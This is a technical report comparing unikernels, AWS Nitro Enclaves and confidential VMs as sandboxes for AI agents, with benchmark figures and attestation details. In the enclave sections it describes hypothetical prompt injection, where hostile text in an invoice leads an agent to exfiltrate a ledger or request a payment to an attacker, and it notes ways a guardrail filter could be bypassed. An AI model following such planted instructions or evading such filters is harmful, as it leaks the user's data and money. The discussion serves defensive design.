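Some unikernels, such as MirageOS, run only applications written for them in a single programming language. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (Moebius, Pfandzelter and Bermbach, 2024) tests OSv and Nanos, which accept existing Linux programs. When a program loads, OSv links it to OSv's own versions of the standard libraries through which most programs reach the kernel. Nanos handles Linux system calls directly, so it can load an ordinary Linux program file.

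### From ClickOS to Unikraft

Unikraft grew out of research on network equipment. Felipe Huici, who now heads the company, worked as a doctoral student in London on software that forwards network traffic from inside a virtual machine. The team combined Mini-OS, a tiny reference system for the Xen hypervisor, with packet-processing software from MIT to create ClickOS, published in 2014. According to InfoQ, ClickOS virtual machines booted in 30 milliseconds and processed 10 gigabits per second. In a 2017 paper, *My VM is Lighter (and Safer) than Your Container*, the team fitted 8,000 virtual machines on one server and matched container start times.

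The team had built each of these machines by hand, including one for caching and another for Python, and had to start again for every new application. In *Fixing the AI Infra Scale Problem by Stuffing 1M Sandboxes*, Huici recalls that people at conferences kept asking whether the system could run some other program, and the answer was always no. Unikraft, an open-source project under the Linux Foundation, provides libraries for building such machines without the manual work. Its founders started the company of the same name at the end of 2022.

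When the team first ran a small image on AWS, they expected it to start in 10 milliseconds, but it took 30 seconds. Nearly all of that time went to the load balancer, the proxy, the controller and launching the virtual machine, so the team rebuilt most of these parts too.

### SEUSS and its snapshots

Adding a language runtime also uses up much of a unikernel's head start. For SEUSS, Cadden and colleagues used Rumprun, a unikernel based on the NetBSD operating system, and timed how long it took to boot with different contents:

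| Contents | Boot time | Snapshot after boot |
|---|---|---|
| Program that prints "Hello World" | 9 ms | 2.1 MB |
| Node.js, printing "Hello World" | 124 ms | 104 MB |
| Node.js with a helper that accepts functions | 280 ms | 115 MB |
| Python, printing "Hello World" | 393 ms | 11 MB |
| Python with a helper that accepts functions | 1,072 ms | 32 MB |

A Python unikernel that was ready for work took over a second to boot, about twice as long as the team's first Docker container with Node.js.

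SEUSS avoids most of this wait with snapshots. It boots one unikernel for each language, runs an empty script so that the compiler and network code finish their first-time work, and saves a snapshot of the memory. When a request arrives for a new function, SEUSS restores that snapshot, loads and compiles the function, and saves a second snapshot containing only the changed pages. Later requests for the same function start from the second snapshot. Storing only the changes takes over 100 MB less space per Node.js function.

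SEUSS took 7.67 milliseconds to run a function it had never run before, 2.95 milliseconds to run one with its own snapshot, and 0.82 milliseconds to run one in a unikernel that had just run it. These times are measured from the request's arrival at a processor core to the result, and include a network connection within the machine. The function only returned "true". Without the empty script, the first two figures were about 40 and 13 milliseconds.

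The fastest new Docker container on the same machine took 541 milliseconds, about 70 times as long as SEUSS took for a new function. But the container started from scratch, while the unikernel started from a snapshot. Without its snapshot, the Node.js unikernel took 280 milliseconds, about half as long as the container. Most of SEUSS's advantage therefore comes from the snapshot. The unikernel makes snapshots simple because nearly everything worth saving is in one address space, and SEUSS can start a new copy in about 0.4 milliseconds.

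Memory sharing also explains how many unikernels SEUSS can hold. The machine, which had 88 GB of memory, held 52,000 idle Node.js unikernels, compared with 3,000 containers and 450 Firecracker microVMs. That is about 1.7 MB per unikernel. They all start from the same 115 MB snapshot and share every page they have not changed. If each agent loaded its own data and changed 100 MB, fewer than 900 would fit.

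Cadden and colleagues also ran SEUSS under load as a server in OpenWhisk, an open-source platform for short functions. When every request was for a new function, SEUSS handled 52 times as many requests as Linux with containers. When the requests were for the same few functions, Linux handled 21% more, because SEUSS passed each request through an extra program. SEUSS completed every request in repeated bursts of 128, while the Linux server began to fail after a few bursts.

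External networking was SEUSS's weak point. Functions that fetched 1 or 10 KB from another server took about 20% longer than in containers, and at 100 KB, Linux had about ten times SEUSS's throughput. The prototype also allowed only connections that started inside the unikernel. The lower throughput would slow an agent that downloads web pages and packages much more than a function that returns "true".

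### Nanos and OSv against Linux

Moebius and colleagues measured unikernels booting from scratch, which separates the effect of unikernels from that of snapshots. They built a small function platform on a compact desktop computer with 64 GiB of memory. It could run a function in a Docker container, under gVisor, or on Firecracker with Nanos, OSv or a minimal Linux guest. Each function had one processor and 512 MiB of memory, and its image was already on the machine.

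The start-up tests used two functions that answered a web request without doing any other work. One was written in Go, which compiles to a single program file, and the other ran on Node.js. Timing ended when the client received the answer, so the results include booting, starting the function and connecting to it, but no traffic outside the machine.

The Go function took about 110 milliseconds on either unikernel, less than a third of its time on the Linux microVM. Docker was slightly faster than the Linux microVM, and gVisor was slowest at 656 milliseconds. According to one sentence in the paper, single starts of the Node.js function took more than twice as long on the unikernels as on Linux. This is probably a wording error, because the surrounding discussion and the burst tests indicate that the unikernels were faster.

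The gap was wider when 100 functions started at once:

| Sandbox | Average start, Go | Average start, Node.js |
|---|---|---|
| OSv | 0.63 s | 3.6 s |
| Nanos | 0.7 s | 3.6 s |
| Linux microVM | 4.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Docker | 6.5 s | 6.4 s |
| gVisor | 7.5 s | 16.7 s |

With Go, the unikernels started six to seven times faster than the Linux microVM, but with Node.js they started only 1.6 times faster. Switching from Go to Node.js added about 3 seconds on the unikernels and 1.6 on the Linux microVM. The ratio shrank partly because Node.js takes longer to start on both, and partly because Linux is better at starting a large, complicated program, as the team's counts of processor instructions confirmed.

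Once a function was running, the choice of sandbox affected network and file performance but not pure calculation. OSv answered up to 44,793 small web requests per second, compared with 24,621 for the Linux microVM, while Nanos produced errors with more than 256 requests in progress. Reading a 50 MiB file took 87 milliseconds in Docker, 123 in the Linux microVM, 181 in OSv and 199 in Nanos. The tests didn't cover writing to disk, which functions seldom do but coding agents do all the time.

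Memory use also depended on the program. With the Go function, a unikernel needed about as much memory as gVisor (24.7 MiB) and about half as much as the Linux microVM, while a Docker container needed only 3.9 MiB. With Node.js, the Nanos unikernel needed 160.8 MiB per copy because it loads the whole program file into memory instead of loading parts on demand.

The unikernels executed more instructions than the Linux microVM while waiting for a request. The Linux microVM executed about 80,000 per second, Nanos 250,000 and OSv more than 9 million. A thousand idle OSv sandboxes would therefore execute more than 9 billion instructions per second, enough to occupy a few processor cores. This is a drawback for agents, which are idle most of the time, unless the platform suspends idle sandboxes.

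Moebius and colleagues conclude that unikernels are promising but less stable and reliable than Linux, and require more expertise to use. One reason is that a unikernel contains no debugging tools, so the developer has to attach a debugger from outside and examine the application and the kernel together.

Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues (2025) compared unikernel-based microVMs on Firecracker with WebAssembly, which isolates programs without a virtual machine. WebAssembly started light functions faster but performed poorly on complex ones. The microVMs took longer to start, but their start times varied little, and they ran heavier work better, especially work with a lot of input and output.

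### What Unikraft's 10 milliseconds cover

Unikraft's platform now runs more than unikernels, so its figures don't always describe unikernels. In the talk, Huici explains that a unikernel is specific to one application, whereas a sandbox or a browser has to be able to run anything. For those, the company cuts down a Linux kernel and adds little more than a small first process that starts the customer's program, so an agent's sandbox on the platform is a trimmed Linux microVM. According to Unikraft, the platform's Release 15 also added Windows virtual machines.

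Huici reports a cold boot time of about 10 milliseconds, which stayed nearly constant as the team started 100,000 virtual machines. The time until a machine's first network packet was somewhat longer, and neither measurement covers the time until a machine runs a useful command. In *The Ten-Millisecond Agent*, Huici (2026) promises the same 10 milliseconds for "a full agent environment", but a note under the page's chart describes the figures as rough values for minimal guests.

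Unikraft (2026) gives a more complete figure in its account of Altrina, a customer whose agents retrieve health records and process insurance claims. Each sandbox holds a browser, files and code execution, and the agent controls it from outside. The sandbox boots in 15 milliseconds, and setting up the network and the agent's connection takes about 200 more, so booting is about 7% of the wait. Altrina's Docker containers had taken 15 to 60 seconds. Other published container starts are much shorter, so most of that time probably went to loading the browser and other programs. The account doesn't explain how the new sandboxes avoid this loading time, but they likely start from a snapshot, which is how the platform handles slow applications.

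Density figures vary by a factor of thousands, depending on whether the virtual machines are awake. Huici demonstrated a server with more than a million virtual machines, each with the nginx web server, but nearly all were asleep. Altrina runs 90 sandboxes on a server, up from 25 to 30 Docker containers. It could run 150 with less margin, but it assumes that all of them may be busy at once and can't accept a crash.

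Sleeping machines need disk space instead of memory. Huici estimates that snapshots of a million machines take 12 terabytes, or 12 MB each, after compression and storing only what has changed. He puts a browser at 4 to 16 GB of memory. Without those savings, 12 terabytes would hold only 3,000 browsers of 4 GB, so the million-machine figure applies to small web servers. Reaching it also took changes to the host, where tens of thousands of virtual network cards had caused waits for the Linux kernel's locks, much as they do with containers.

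### Netlify's move to microVMs

Netlify, a web hosting company, is the largest production example. Its customers write short JavaScript programs called edge functions, which run before a page loads, for instance to check a login. Netlify runs these functions about a billion times a day. It used to send them to an outside service that ran them in V8 isolates. In September 2026, it announced that they now run in Firecracker microVMs on its own network, where Unikraft's software manages the microVMs.

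Netlify's *5x faster Edge Functions* (2026) gives a median of 5 to 6 milliseconds for a warm request, compared with 25 to 40 before. This includes routing the request to a server, entering the microVM, running the function and producing the first part of the response, but not the visitor's connection to Netlify. About 1.2% of requests reach a region that doesn't yet have the customer's image, and fetching it takes about 9 milliseconds on average.

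Netlify's microVMs start in about 2 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, according to Firerun's *Netlify Moves Edge Functions Off V8 Isolates, Claims 5x Speedup* (2026). Netlify saves a snapshot of each microVM when its JavaScript server is ready and restores it when a request arrives, so the 2 milliseconds are most likely the restore time. Firerun doesn't report whether they include network set-up.

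As Firerun points out, Netlify also replaced a distant service with its own servers when it moved from isolates to microVMs, and most of the gain probably comes from the shorter route. These results therefore don't show that microVMs are faster than isolates. Unikraft reports a larger gain for the same move, from roughly 50 milliseconds to 6, but doesn't explain the different starting point.

They don't say much about unikernels either, because neither Netlify's announcement nor Firerun's report names the guest's kernel. The published start times compare as follows:

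| Source | Guest | Time | Where the clock stops | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadden and colleagues | Unikernel from a snapshot | 7.67 ms | Result of an empty function | Connection inside the machine |
| Moebius and colleagues | Unikernel, booted | 110 ms | Web answer from an empty function | Connection inside the machine |
| Huici | Trimmed Linux for sandboxes | 10 ms | Boot | Not included |
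| Unikraft, on Altrina | Probably trimmed Linux | 15 ms + 200 ms | Boot, then agent connected | In the 200 ms |
| Firerun, on Netlify | Not stated | 2 ms (p99) | MicroVM started | Not stated |
| Netlify | Not stated | 5–6 ms | First part of the answer | Within Netlify's network |

Only the first two rows certainly describe unikernels, and both used functions that do nothing.

Each version of a Netlify customer's site has its own microVM, which serves one visitor after another. As with ordinary AWS Lambda functions, this separates customers from each other but doesn't separate the visitors to a single site. An agent platform that gave every user a separate sandbox would have to create far more of them.

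### A strong outer wall and a weak inner one

On Firecracker, a unikernel has the same outer boundary as a Linux guest. Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* bases its case against containers on this boundary.

Huici supports the case by comparing the amount of shared code, which is tens of millions of lines for Linux and far less for a hypervisor. This overstates the advantage of virtual machines on a Linux host, where KVM is part of the same large kernel. Their advantage there is that a guest can reach only a small part of that kernel.

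A unikernel could narrow the interface between guest and host further. Moebius and colleagues mention Solo5, a layer that offers a guest only a few operations, such as sending a network packet, reading a disk block or getting the time. Firecracker has to support whatever a full Linux kernel needs. Nanos and OSv ran on Firecracker in the tests, so they didn't have the advantage of a narrower interface.

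SEUSS uses Solo5, but it doesn't use a hypervisor to separate its unikernels. They run as ordinary programs on a small research kernel, which isolates them with the processor's memory protection. The whole system runs inside one virtual machine. Its 52,000 unikernels therefore don't have the same isolation guarantee as the 450 microVMs. Cadden and colleagues argue that the narrow interface is effective against attacks, but their kernel hasn't been tested by years of hostile use, as KVM and Firecracker have.

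A unikernel guest has less code than a Linux guest, which means fewer flaws to exploit, and an intruder finds no shell or spare programs to use. But the application and kernel share a single address space, so a flaw in the application can give an attacker control of the kernel too. On Linux, the attacker would need a second flaw. This difference matters little for separating customers, because Firecracker's design already assumes that the guest's kernel is hostile, but it matters more within one customer's session. Sandlock, for example, confines each command with Linux features that a unikernel would have to supply itself, so a platform couldn't count on adding this second layer of protection.

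Unikernels may also lack hardening, the defences that make a flaw harder to exploit. Linux loads programs at unpredictable addresses and can refuse to execute memory that holds data. A unikernel has such defences only if its developers built them in, which varies by project. Moebius and colleagues tested speed, memory and stability, but not hardening. An operator would have to check the particular unikernel and version, however small it is.

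### Shells, packages and browsers

An agent's ordinary tools are hard to run in a unikernel, which is built for a single application. A coding agent does much of its work through a shell, which starts a new process for nearly every command. On Linux, the shell copies itself, then loads the new program into the copy. The shell and its copy use the same memory addresses for different contents, which is impossible in a single address space.

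Installing packages raises the same problem, because Python's installer often starts a compiler or another helper program, and many system packages run scripts in a shell. Installation also needs a writable file system, but Moebius and colleagues set up OSv with a read-only one. A browser such as Chromium splits its work among many processes and confines them with Linux's isolation features.

The accounting firm's agent could still run some scripts in a unikernel that already contained Python and pandas. A script that only added up figures from the ledger would work, but one that called a separate program to convert PDF invoices would fail unless the platform ran the converter in another unikernel and passed the files between them. The developer would have to anticipate each such program, which is difficult because a coding agent writes its scripts as it works.

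Moebius and colleagues considered including Unikraft in their study but left it out because it was not compatible enough with either Firecracker or Linux. They expect that no imitation of Linux will ever be perfect and that some existing programs will always break.

Unikraft's first reply is that its compatibility layer lets Linux applications run on its unikernel unmodified. The study dates from 2024, and the software may have closed some of the gap since then. Still, an application that runs unmodified may be a single web server or database, which is much less demanding than an agent that installs and starts other programs.

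The second reply is that customers don't have to care what is inside. Unikraft says, "If it fits in a Dockerfile, it runs" (a Dockerfile contains the instructions for building a container image). This is credible for a platform that can use a Linux kernel whenever a unikernel would fail, but it answers the objection by giving up the unikernel. Huici himself writes that each agent needs a whole Linux distribution because nobody can predict what it will use.

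According to an InfoQ comparison, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and AWS run code written by agents in containers, isolates, gVisor and microVMs. The comparison lists no unikernels.

Agents would also gain little from a faster boot if each keeps one sandbox for a session. According to the Firecracker project's home page, a microVM boots in under 125 milliseconds. Cutting that to 10 milliseconds would save about 0.01% of a 20-minute session. If every 0.3-second tool call started a new sandbox, the same cut would reduce startup from 29% to 3% of the total time. Unikernels therefore fit best where calls are short and the tool always runs the same program, such as one that looks up exchange rates. The accounting firm's agent could call that tool in a unikernel and keep its shell, packages and browser in a Linux microVM.

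## What do AWS Nitro Enclaves protect, and how fast are they?

Even the server's administrator can't access an enclave's memory, unlike the memory of a container, microVM or unikernel. AWS offers one kind of enclave, Nitro Enclaves, on the servers it rents out. Code in these enclaves computes at full speed, but each rented server can hold only four, and the customer still has to trust AWS.

### A virtual machine with no disk or network

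EC2, AWS's server rental service, usually gives a customer a virtual machine, which AWS calls an instance. An enclave is a second virtual machine that the customer creates with processor cores and memory taken from an instance, known as the parent. The Nitro hypervisor, which AWS runs beneath both machines, blocks the parent's access to those cores and that memory. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* states that an enclave has no persistent storage, no external network and no way to log in. Even the parent's root user, who can normally do anything on a machine, can't read the data inside the enclave.

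An enclave has its cores to itself, even when idle. It also needs at least 64 MiB of memory in large unbroken blocks, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves*.

Data can enter or leave an enclave only through vsock, a local connection between the enclave and its parent. Programs use vsock much like a network connection, but they identify a virtual machine by an assigned number instead of an internet address. Two enclaves can't connect to each other directly, even if they have the same parent.

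To reach the internet, a program in an enclave therefore needs a proxy on the parent that forwards its traffic. Many programs can't use vsock, so they need a second proxy inside the enclave to translate. The parent's administrator can read, change or drop anything that passes through the parent, so the program has to encrypt sensitive traffic before it leaves the enclave.

### From image file to secret key

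Suppose a hosting company runs an accounting firm's ledger software on an EC2 instance, and the firm doesn't want the hosting company's staff to read the ledger. The firm encrypts the ledger before sending it and wants only an enclave running the agreed software to receive the decryption key.

The developer packages the software as a Docker image, which AWS's command-line tool, nitro-cli, converts into an enclave image file. The file contains a Linux kernel, its start-up options and at least two ramdisks, which are file systems held in memory. Any Linux computer can build the file, according to AWS's *Creating an enclave*, but only a parent instance can run it. The tool also prints hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any byte of the file's contents changes.

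The administrator first reserves cores and memory for enclaves on the parent instance. The launch command allocates the requested amount from this reserve, copies the image into the reserved memory and has the hypervisor start the enclave. The enclave's kernel boots, and its first process sends the parent one byte to confirm the boot.

The software is now running but has no secrets. To get the ledger key, it must go through attestation, which means presenting signed evidence of the code the enclave started with. The enclave generates a public and private key pair, then requests an attestation document from the hypervisor. The document contains the public key and the hashes of the image, and the hypervisor signs it on AWS's behalf. The enclave sends the document through the parent to AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), where the firm has set a policy listing the image hashes of enclaves that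 may receive the ledger key.

KMS checks the signature and the hashes, then encrypts the ledger key with the enclave's public key. The parent passes the reply to the enclave but can't decrypt it, because only the enclave has the private key. If the hosting company had altered the software, the hashes would not match and KMS would not send the key.

The firm could use another key service, but that service would have to check the documents itself. It would normally send the enclave a random number to include in the document, so that the parent can't present an old document as a new one.

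### What the hashes cover

The security company Trail of Bits worked out how AWS calculates the hashes, which are stored in numbered registers called PCRs. With H for the hash function SHA-384, Z for 48 zero bytes and ‖ for joining data end to end, Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* gives:

PCR0 = H(Z ‖ H(kernel ‖ options ‖ all ramdisks))

PCR1 = H(Z ‖ H(kernel ‖ options ‖ first ramdisk))

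PCR2 = H(Z ‖ H(remaining ramdisks))

The first ramdisk contains AWS's start-up program and a driver, and the second contains the customer's software. PCR0 covers everything but doesn't record where one part ends and the next begins. Moving bytes from the start of the second ramdisk to the end of the first therefore leaves PCR0 unchanged, though it changes PCR1 and PCR2. Trail of Bits knew of no way to exploit this but recommends checking all three PCRs.

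A matching hash proves which image file the enclave started from, but not that the image is safe. The accounting firm still has to connect the hash to source code that someone has reviewed. It can try building the image from that source and comparing hashes, but AWS's standard tool often produces different files from the same source. Turnkey, a company that manages keys for digital wallets, uses a separate build system so that outsiders can reproduce its enclave images byte for byte.

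Checking is harder still when two enclaves have to verify each other. If enclave A's image contains B's hash and B's contains A's, updating one hash changes the other, without end. Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, avoids this by putting a shared description of both programs in each image instead of a hash. Each enclave can reconstruct the other's source code from this description, much as some programs can print their own source code. Enclave A then rebuilds B's image from that source and calculates the hash itself. This took about 6.8 seconds for a very small program and would take longer for a larger one.

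### Who can still reach the data

An enclave protects its data from the parent instance, including every program and administrator on it. In the example, this protects the data from the hosting company and anyone who breaks into the company's instance. The parent can still stop the enclave or withhold its messages at any time.

Users of Nitro Enclaves still have to trust AWS, because it controls the hypervisor, the hardware and the key that signs attestation documents. A dishonest or compromised AWS could sign false evidence or read an enclave's memory. Lutsch, Franck and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Analysis of AWS Nitro Enclaves for Database Workloads* that AWS could in theory install a modified hypervisor and copy the memory out. Nitro Enclaves don't encrypt memory themselves, although some of the processors they run on do. Part of AWS's response is that it built the hypervisor without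 general-purpose administrative functions, which leaves its staff fewer ways to gain access, but outsiders can't fully verify this.

Whether trusting AWS is acceptable depends on whom the customer wants protection from. An accounting firm that already keeps its files with AWS but doesn't know the hosting company's staff benefits considerably. A firm that wants protection from AWS needs a different design, such as a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts.

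Developers still have to handle some risks themselves. In a companion post on the attack surface, Trail of Bits advises them to plan for side channels (leaks through things like timing or shared parts of the processor), sources of randomness and the handling of time.

### What an agent can still do inside

An enclave mainly protects its code and data from the host, whereas containers and microVMs mainly protect the host from the code they run. An enclave is also a virtual machine, so hostile code inside it can't directly read the parent instance's memory. But like any other sandbox, it doesn't stop that code from misusing the data and connections the code has.

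If the accounting firm ran its whole agent in an enclave, the enclave would hold the decrypted ledger and need a proxy to reach the agent's model. Malicious instructions in an invoice could then lead the agent to write a script that sends the ledger to an attacker. The enclave would run the script, and a proxy that forwards traffic to any address would deliver the data. Encryption could make the theft harder to notice, because the hosting company couldn't read the outgoing data.

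Attestation doesn't help here either. The hashes cover the image at start-up, not the script that the model writes ten minutes later.

Designers who run untrusted code in enclaves add a sandbox inside. *Kettle* (2026), a paper on proving how software was built, describes an earlier system that compiles other people's code in an enclave or a similar environment. A trusted program there records a hash of the source, runs the build in an inner sandbox based on gVisor, and records the result. The sandbox keeps the build from interfering with the trusted program.

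*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses an enclave to prove that an agent's developer has not switched off a promised safety filter. The enclave's hashes cover the filter and the program that enforces it, and the developer's private agent is loaded afterwards. Every answer can come with an attestation document that contains a hash of the answer. In tests, the user's check caught all 210 attempts to alter the filter, the document or the answer.

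A genuine filter can still make mistakes, and the content filter in the tests caught only 54% of unsafe text. A developer can also look for wording that gets past the filter, since its code has to be public. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the filter altogether. Jin and colleagues suggest loading only text instructions for the agent, with no executable code, but that would exclude most coding agents.

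### Vsock against ordinary networking

Lutsch and colleagues, database researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the German AI research centre DFKI, published the most detailed performance tests. They ran the in-memory database Redis on an EC2 instance with 32 cores and a 100 gigabit per second network card, and repeated each experiment at least nine times.

Redis handled as many requests inside the enclave as outside when its test clients also ran inside. The enclave is an ordinary virtual machine with its own cores, so computing in memory is no slower there.

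The test then placed the clients outside the enclave, as they would be in a real service, and two proxies connected them to Redis through vsock. Throughput fell by up to 92.5%, and each request took up to 20 times as long. The test used ten clients that each stored small values, which makes communication delays very visible.

To find the cause, Lutsch and colleagues tested the parts separately. A proxy between two ordinary network connections slowed Redis only slightly, and so did placing the clients on another instance. Vsock by itself was also fairly quick:

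| Connection | Result for vsock | Compared with ordinary networking |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip, small message | About 80 microseconds | About 50% longer than between two instances in the same AWS zone |
| Data rate, Intel instances | 10–15 Gbit/s on average | Up to 200 Gbit/s on AWS's fastest network connections |
| Round trip with a proxy | More than 10 times the network's | The network figure has no proxy |

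Most of the loss in the Redis test therefore seems to come from the proxies, which translate between vsock and ordinary network traffic. The test used socat, a general-purpose tool, for this translation, and more runs failed as the number of clients grew. A better proxy, or a program written for vsock, would probably perform much better.

A larger instance or a faster network card didn't raise the data rate. It peaked with four to eight parallel connections, and data entered the enclave up to twice as fast as it left. An AMD instance reached about 25 Gbit/s, while one with AWS's own Graviton processor was nearly ten times slower than the Intel and AMD instances. Adding enclaves raised the combined rate, but only up to three enclaves for incoming data and two for outgoing.

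These limits would hardly matter to the accounting firm. At 10 Gbit/s, a 100 MB ledger enters the enclave in 0.08 seconds, and a round trip takes about half a millisecond, even though it is ten times slower than the network's. The limits matter more to a database that answers thousands of small requests per second, or to an agent that downloads large packages for every task.

Jin and colleagues measured a larger delay with a complete agent. They ran OpenClaw in an enclave and called OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over the internet. Responses took 2.83 seconds in the enclave and 2.05 seconds outside it for one set of questions, and 2.41 and 1.93 seconds for another. Safety checks also took 28 to 30% longer in the enclave. The team attributes the added time to encryption and the network proxies.

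Vsock alone probably doesn't explain an extra half second or more per response, because adding that much would take thousands of round trips. Response times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds for the slowest average. Part of the difference may therefore come from the model service, the proxies' handling of long connections, or chance.

### How long an enclave takes to start

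AWS doesn't seem to publish a start time for Nitro Enclaves, but Imamura, of the Japanese company Acompany, measured an average of 1.36 to 1.68 seconds from the launch command to the application's first instruction. The enclaves ran on a small Graviton instance, and each had two virtual processors (vCPUs) and 2 GiB of memory. Their images were 42 or 50 MB, and Imamura ran each one ten times.

The runs varied by only about 0.04 seconds, so the averages are fairly reliable for this set-up. However, the enclaves ran in debug mode, which lets the parent read their output. The hypervisor also replaces the hashes in attestation documents with zeros in this mode, so these enclaves could not have obtained a key. Imamura started one enclave at a time, and there seems to be no published test of starting many at once.

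Start time probably grows with image size, because the parent has to copy the whole file into memory. The 50 MB images took about 0.2 seconds longer than the 42 MB ones, but two images of the same size also differed by 0.12 seconds, so the test can't establish how much time each extra megabyte adds. An agent's image with Python, build tools and a browser would be many times larger.

The firm's software can't read the ledger until it also has the key. Jin and colleagues measured 98 milliseconds to produce an attestation document. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) reports 95th-percentile times of 4.8 milliseconds to check a document and 4.0 milliseconds to set up an encrypted connection. Adding these times to the enclave's start-up time gives roughly 1.5 to 1.8 seconds from launch to a protected connection, though the figures come from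 three different set-ups. Waiting for the reply from KMS would add to that.

Starting an enclave is slower than restoring a snapshot or claiming a sandbox from a warm pool. If each 0.3-second tool call had its own enclave and waited 1.5 seconds for it to start, startup would take 83% of the total time. For a service that runs for weeks, 1.5 seconds is negligible.

A platform could start enclaves in advance and send them a customer's key later. But it can't save memory by suspending idle enclaves in the usual way, because AWS doesn't allow hibernation on an instance that uses enclaves. An enclave also can't move to another parent instance.

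### Four enclaves per instance

AWS allows at most four enclaves per parent instance, whatever the instance's size, so running 10,000 agents at once, each in its own enclave, would require at least 2,500 parent instances. In Google's density test, a server with 48 virtual processors held 61 always-running microVMs, whereas an EC2 instance of that size could hold at most four enclaves.

Processors add a second limit. On most Intel and AMD instances, each core counts as two vCPUs, and an enclave must have whole cores. According to AWS's *Working with multiple enclaves* (2025), the parent must keep at least two vCPUs for itself. If *n* enclaves each have *c* vCPUs, the parent therefore needs at least

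V = nc + 2.

Four enclaves with 4 vCPUs each need 18. Many families of instances come with 16 or 32 vCPUs but nothing between, so the customer has to rent the larger size or settle for three enclaves:

| vCPUs per enclave | vCPUs of the parent | Enclaves on each parent | Parents for 10,000 agents | vCPUs rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 3,334 | 26,672 |
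| 2 | 16 | 4 | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 3 | 3,334 | 53,344 |
| 4 | 32 | 4 | 2,500 | 80,000 |

In both cases, using more than the minimum number of parent instances costs less. With 2 vCPUs per enclave, three enclaves exactly fill an 8-vCPU instance, and the total cost is a third lower than with four enclaves on each 16-vCPU instance. The spare vCPUs on the larger instances can do other work, but they can't run a fifth enclave.

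Dedicated cores are also wasteful because agents are idle most of the time. Most of DeepSeek's sandboxes use 5% of their CPU capacity or less. If 10,000 agents with 2 vCPUs each averaged 5%, they would occupy 20,000 vCPUs but use only as much CPU time as 1,000 fully busy ones.

Memory is also a problem because an enclave has no disk and must keep all its software in memory. Unlike microVMs restored from one snapshot, enclaves can't share copies. Even the smallest of Zheng and colleagues' coding-agent images, at 2.9 GB, would therefore take up about 29 TB across 10,000 enclaves.

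AWS charges nothing extra for enclaves, but the parent instance has to be large enough to hold them. Jin and colleagues paid $0.192 an hour for their parent instance, 18.5 times the $0.0104 an hour for a small instance that could have run the same agent without an enclave. Much of the difference arises because Intel and AMD parents must have at least 4 vCPUs, which is more than an ordinary agent needs.

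### Keys, signatures and gateways

Enclaves fit parts of an agent system that hold a valuable secret, run a small fixed program and exchange short messages. Handling keys is the clearest case. A website uses a private key to prove its identity to visitors, and anyone who copies the key may be able to impersonate the site. AWS Certificate Manager for Nitro Enclaves keeps the private key in an enclave while the web server NGINX runs on the parent instance. AWS says neither the instance nor any user can view or export the key.

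An intruder who controls the parent instance can still ask the enclave to use the key, but only until the administrator removes the intruder. Similarly, if the accounting firm's agent can request bank payments from an enclave that holds the signing key, hostile text in an invoice can't make the agent reveal the key, but could make it request a payment to the attacker.

The enclave therefore has to check each request before signing. It could accept only known recipients and amounts below a limit, and the firm's policy would withhold the key from any enclave with altered rules. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) proposes further checks for a protected key store. Only registered agents can open a session, and the system locks the user's original instruction before the agent reads anything from outside, so that hostile text can't replace it.

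Rules that depend on past activity, such as a daily spending limit, are harder to enforce. An enclave has no disk, so if it keeps the day's total only in memory, the parent can reset the total by restarting the enclave. The total has to be stored outside the enclave in a form that the parent can't alter or replace with an older copy.

Enclaves also suit policy gateways, which an agent's outgoing requests pass through. Wang and Tian designed one for companies that forward requests to several model providers. Such a company can normally read every prompt and could secretly use a cheaper model than the customer paid for. In their design, the company's ordinary servers manage accounts and forward encrypted messages. Only the program in the enclave can decrypt a request, choose a provider that the customer has approved, add the provider's password and sign a record of what it did. Prices and rules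 arrive as signed data, so changing them doesn't change the enclave's hashes.

Wang and Tian ran a prototype in a Nitro Enclave with two vCPUs and 512 MiB of memory. It completed 30 live requests, and the company's side stored no prompts, answers or passwords. The first part of each answer took about 1.3 seconds to arrive, mostly because of the model. Wang and Tian also report a peak of 10,650 requests per second, but they measured this on a Mac, without an enclave or vsock.

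One enclave can serve many agents in this way. Tool calls in the TraceLab logs were 24 seconds apart on average. If each of 10,000 agents asked for a signature that often, the enclave would receive about 417 requests per second. *PASS* (2026), a system for dividing blockchain wallets into subaccounts, created about 18,300 withdrawal requests per second in a Nitro Enclave. That test probably left out vsock, since a client that waits 80 microseconds for each answer can't send more than 12,500 requests per second. Both figures are far above 417. The agents could run in ordinary microVMs, and the platform would need a few enclaves instead of 10,000, on separate parents in case one failed.

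## Can confidential virtual machines hold one agent each?

A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) is a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts and shields from the hypervisor. Unlike a Nitro Enclave, it can have a disk and a network connection, so an agent can use its usual shell, packages and browser inside. A server can run about 500 confidential VMs, so giving each agent its own is possible, but each one uses far more memory than a microVM and often takes several seconds to start. Most proposed ways to reduce this memory use and startup time put many agents into one confidential VM, which weakens the separation between them.

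### Trusting the processor instead of the hypervisor

Nitro Enclaves rely on AWS's hypervisor to keep others out of their memory. With AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the processor does this instead, by encrypting each confidential VM's memory with a separate key that the hypervisor can't obtain. AMD processors also check a table of which VM owns each page of memory, so that the host can't secretly swap one page for another.

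The hypervisor still schedules the virtual machine on the processor and handles its disk and network traffic. Whenever control passes to the hypervisor, something has to hide the contents of the processor's registers. Intel does this with the TDX Module, a trusted program that runs in a protected processor mode, saves the registers and passes on only what the hypervisor needs. Niroula and colleagues explain that AMD builds this function into the processor and its firmware.

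Attestation works much as it does for Nitro, except that the signature ultimately depends on AMD's or Intel's keys rather than AWS's. The accounting firm would no longer have to trust the cloud provider's hypervisor, but it would have to trust the chip maker and the Linux kernel inside the virtual machine. As with an enclave, the host can still shut down the virtual machine.

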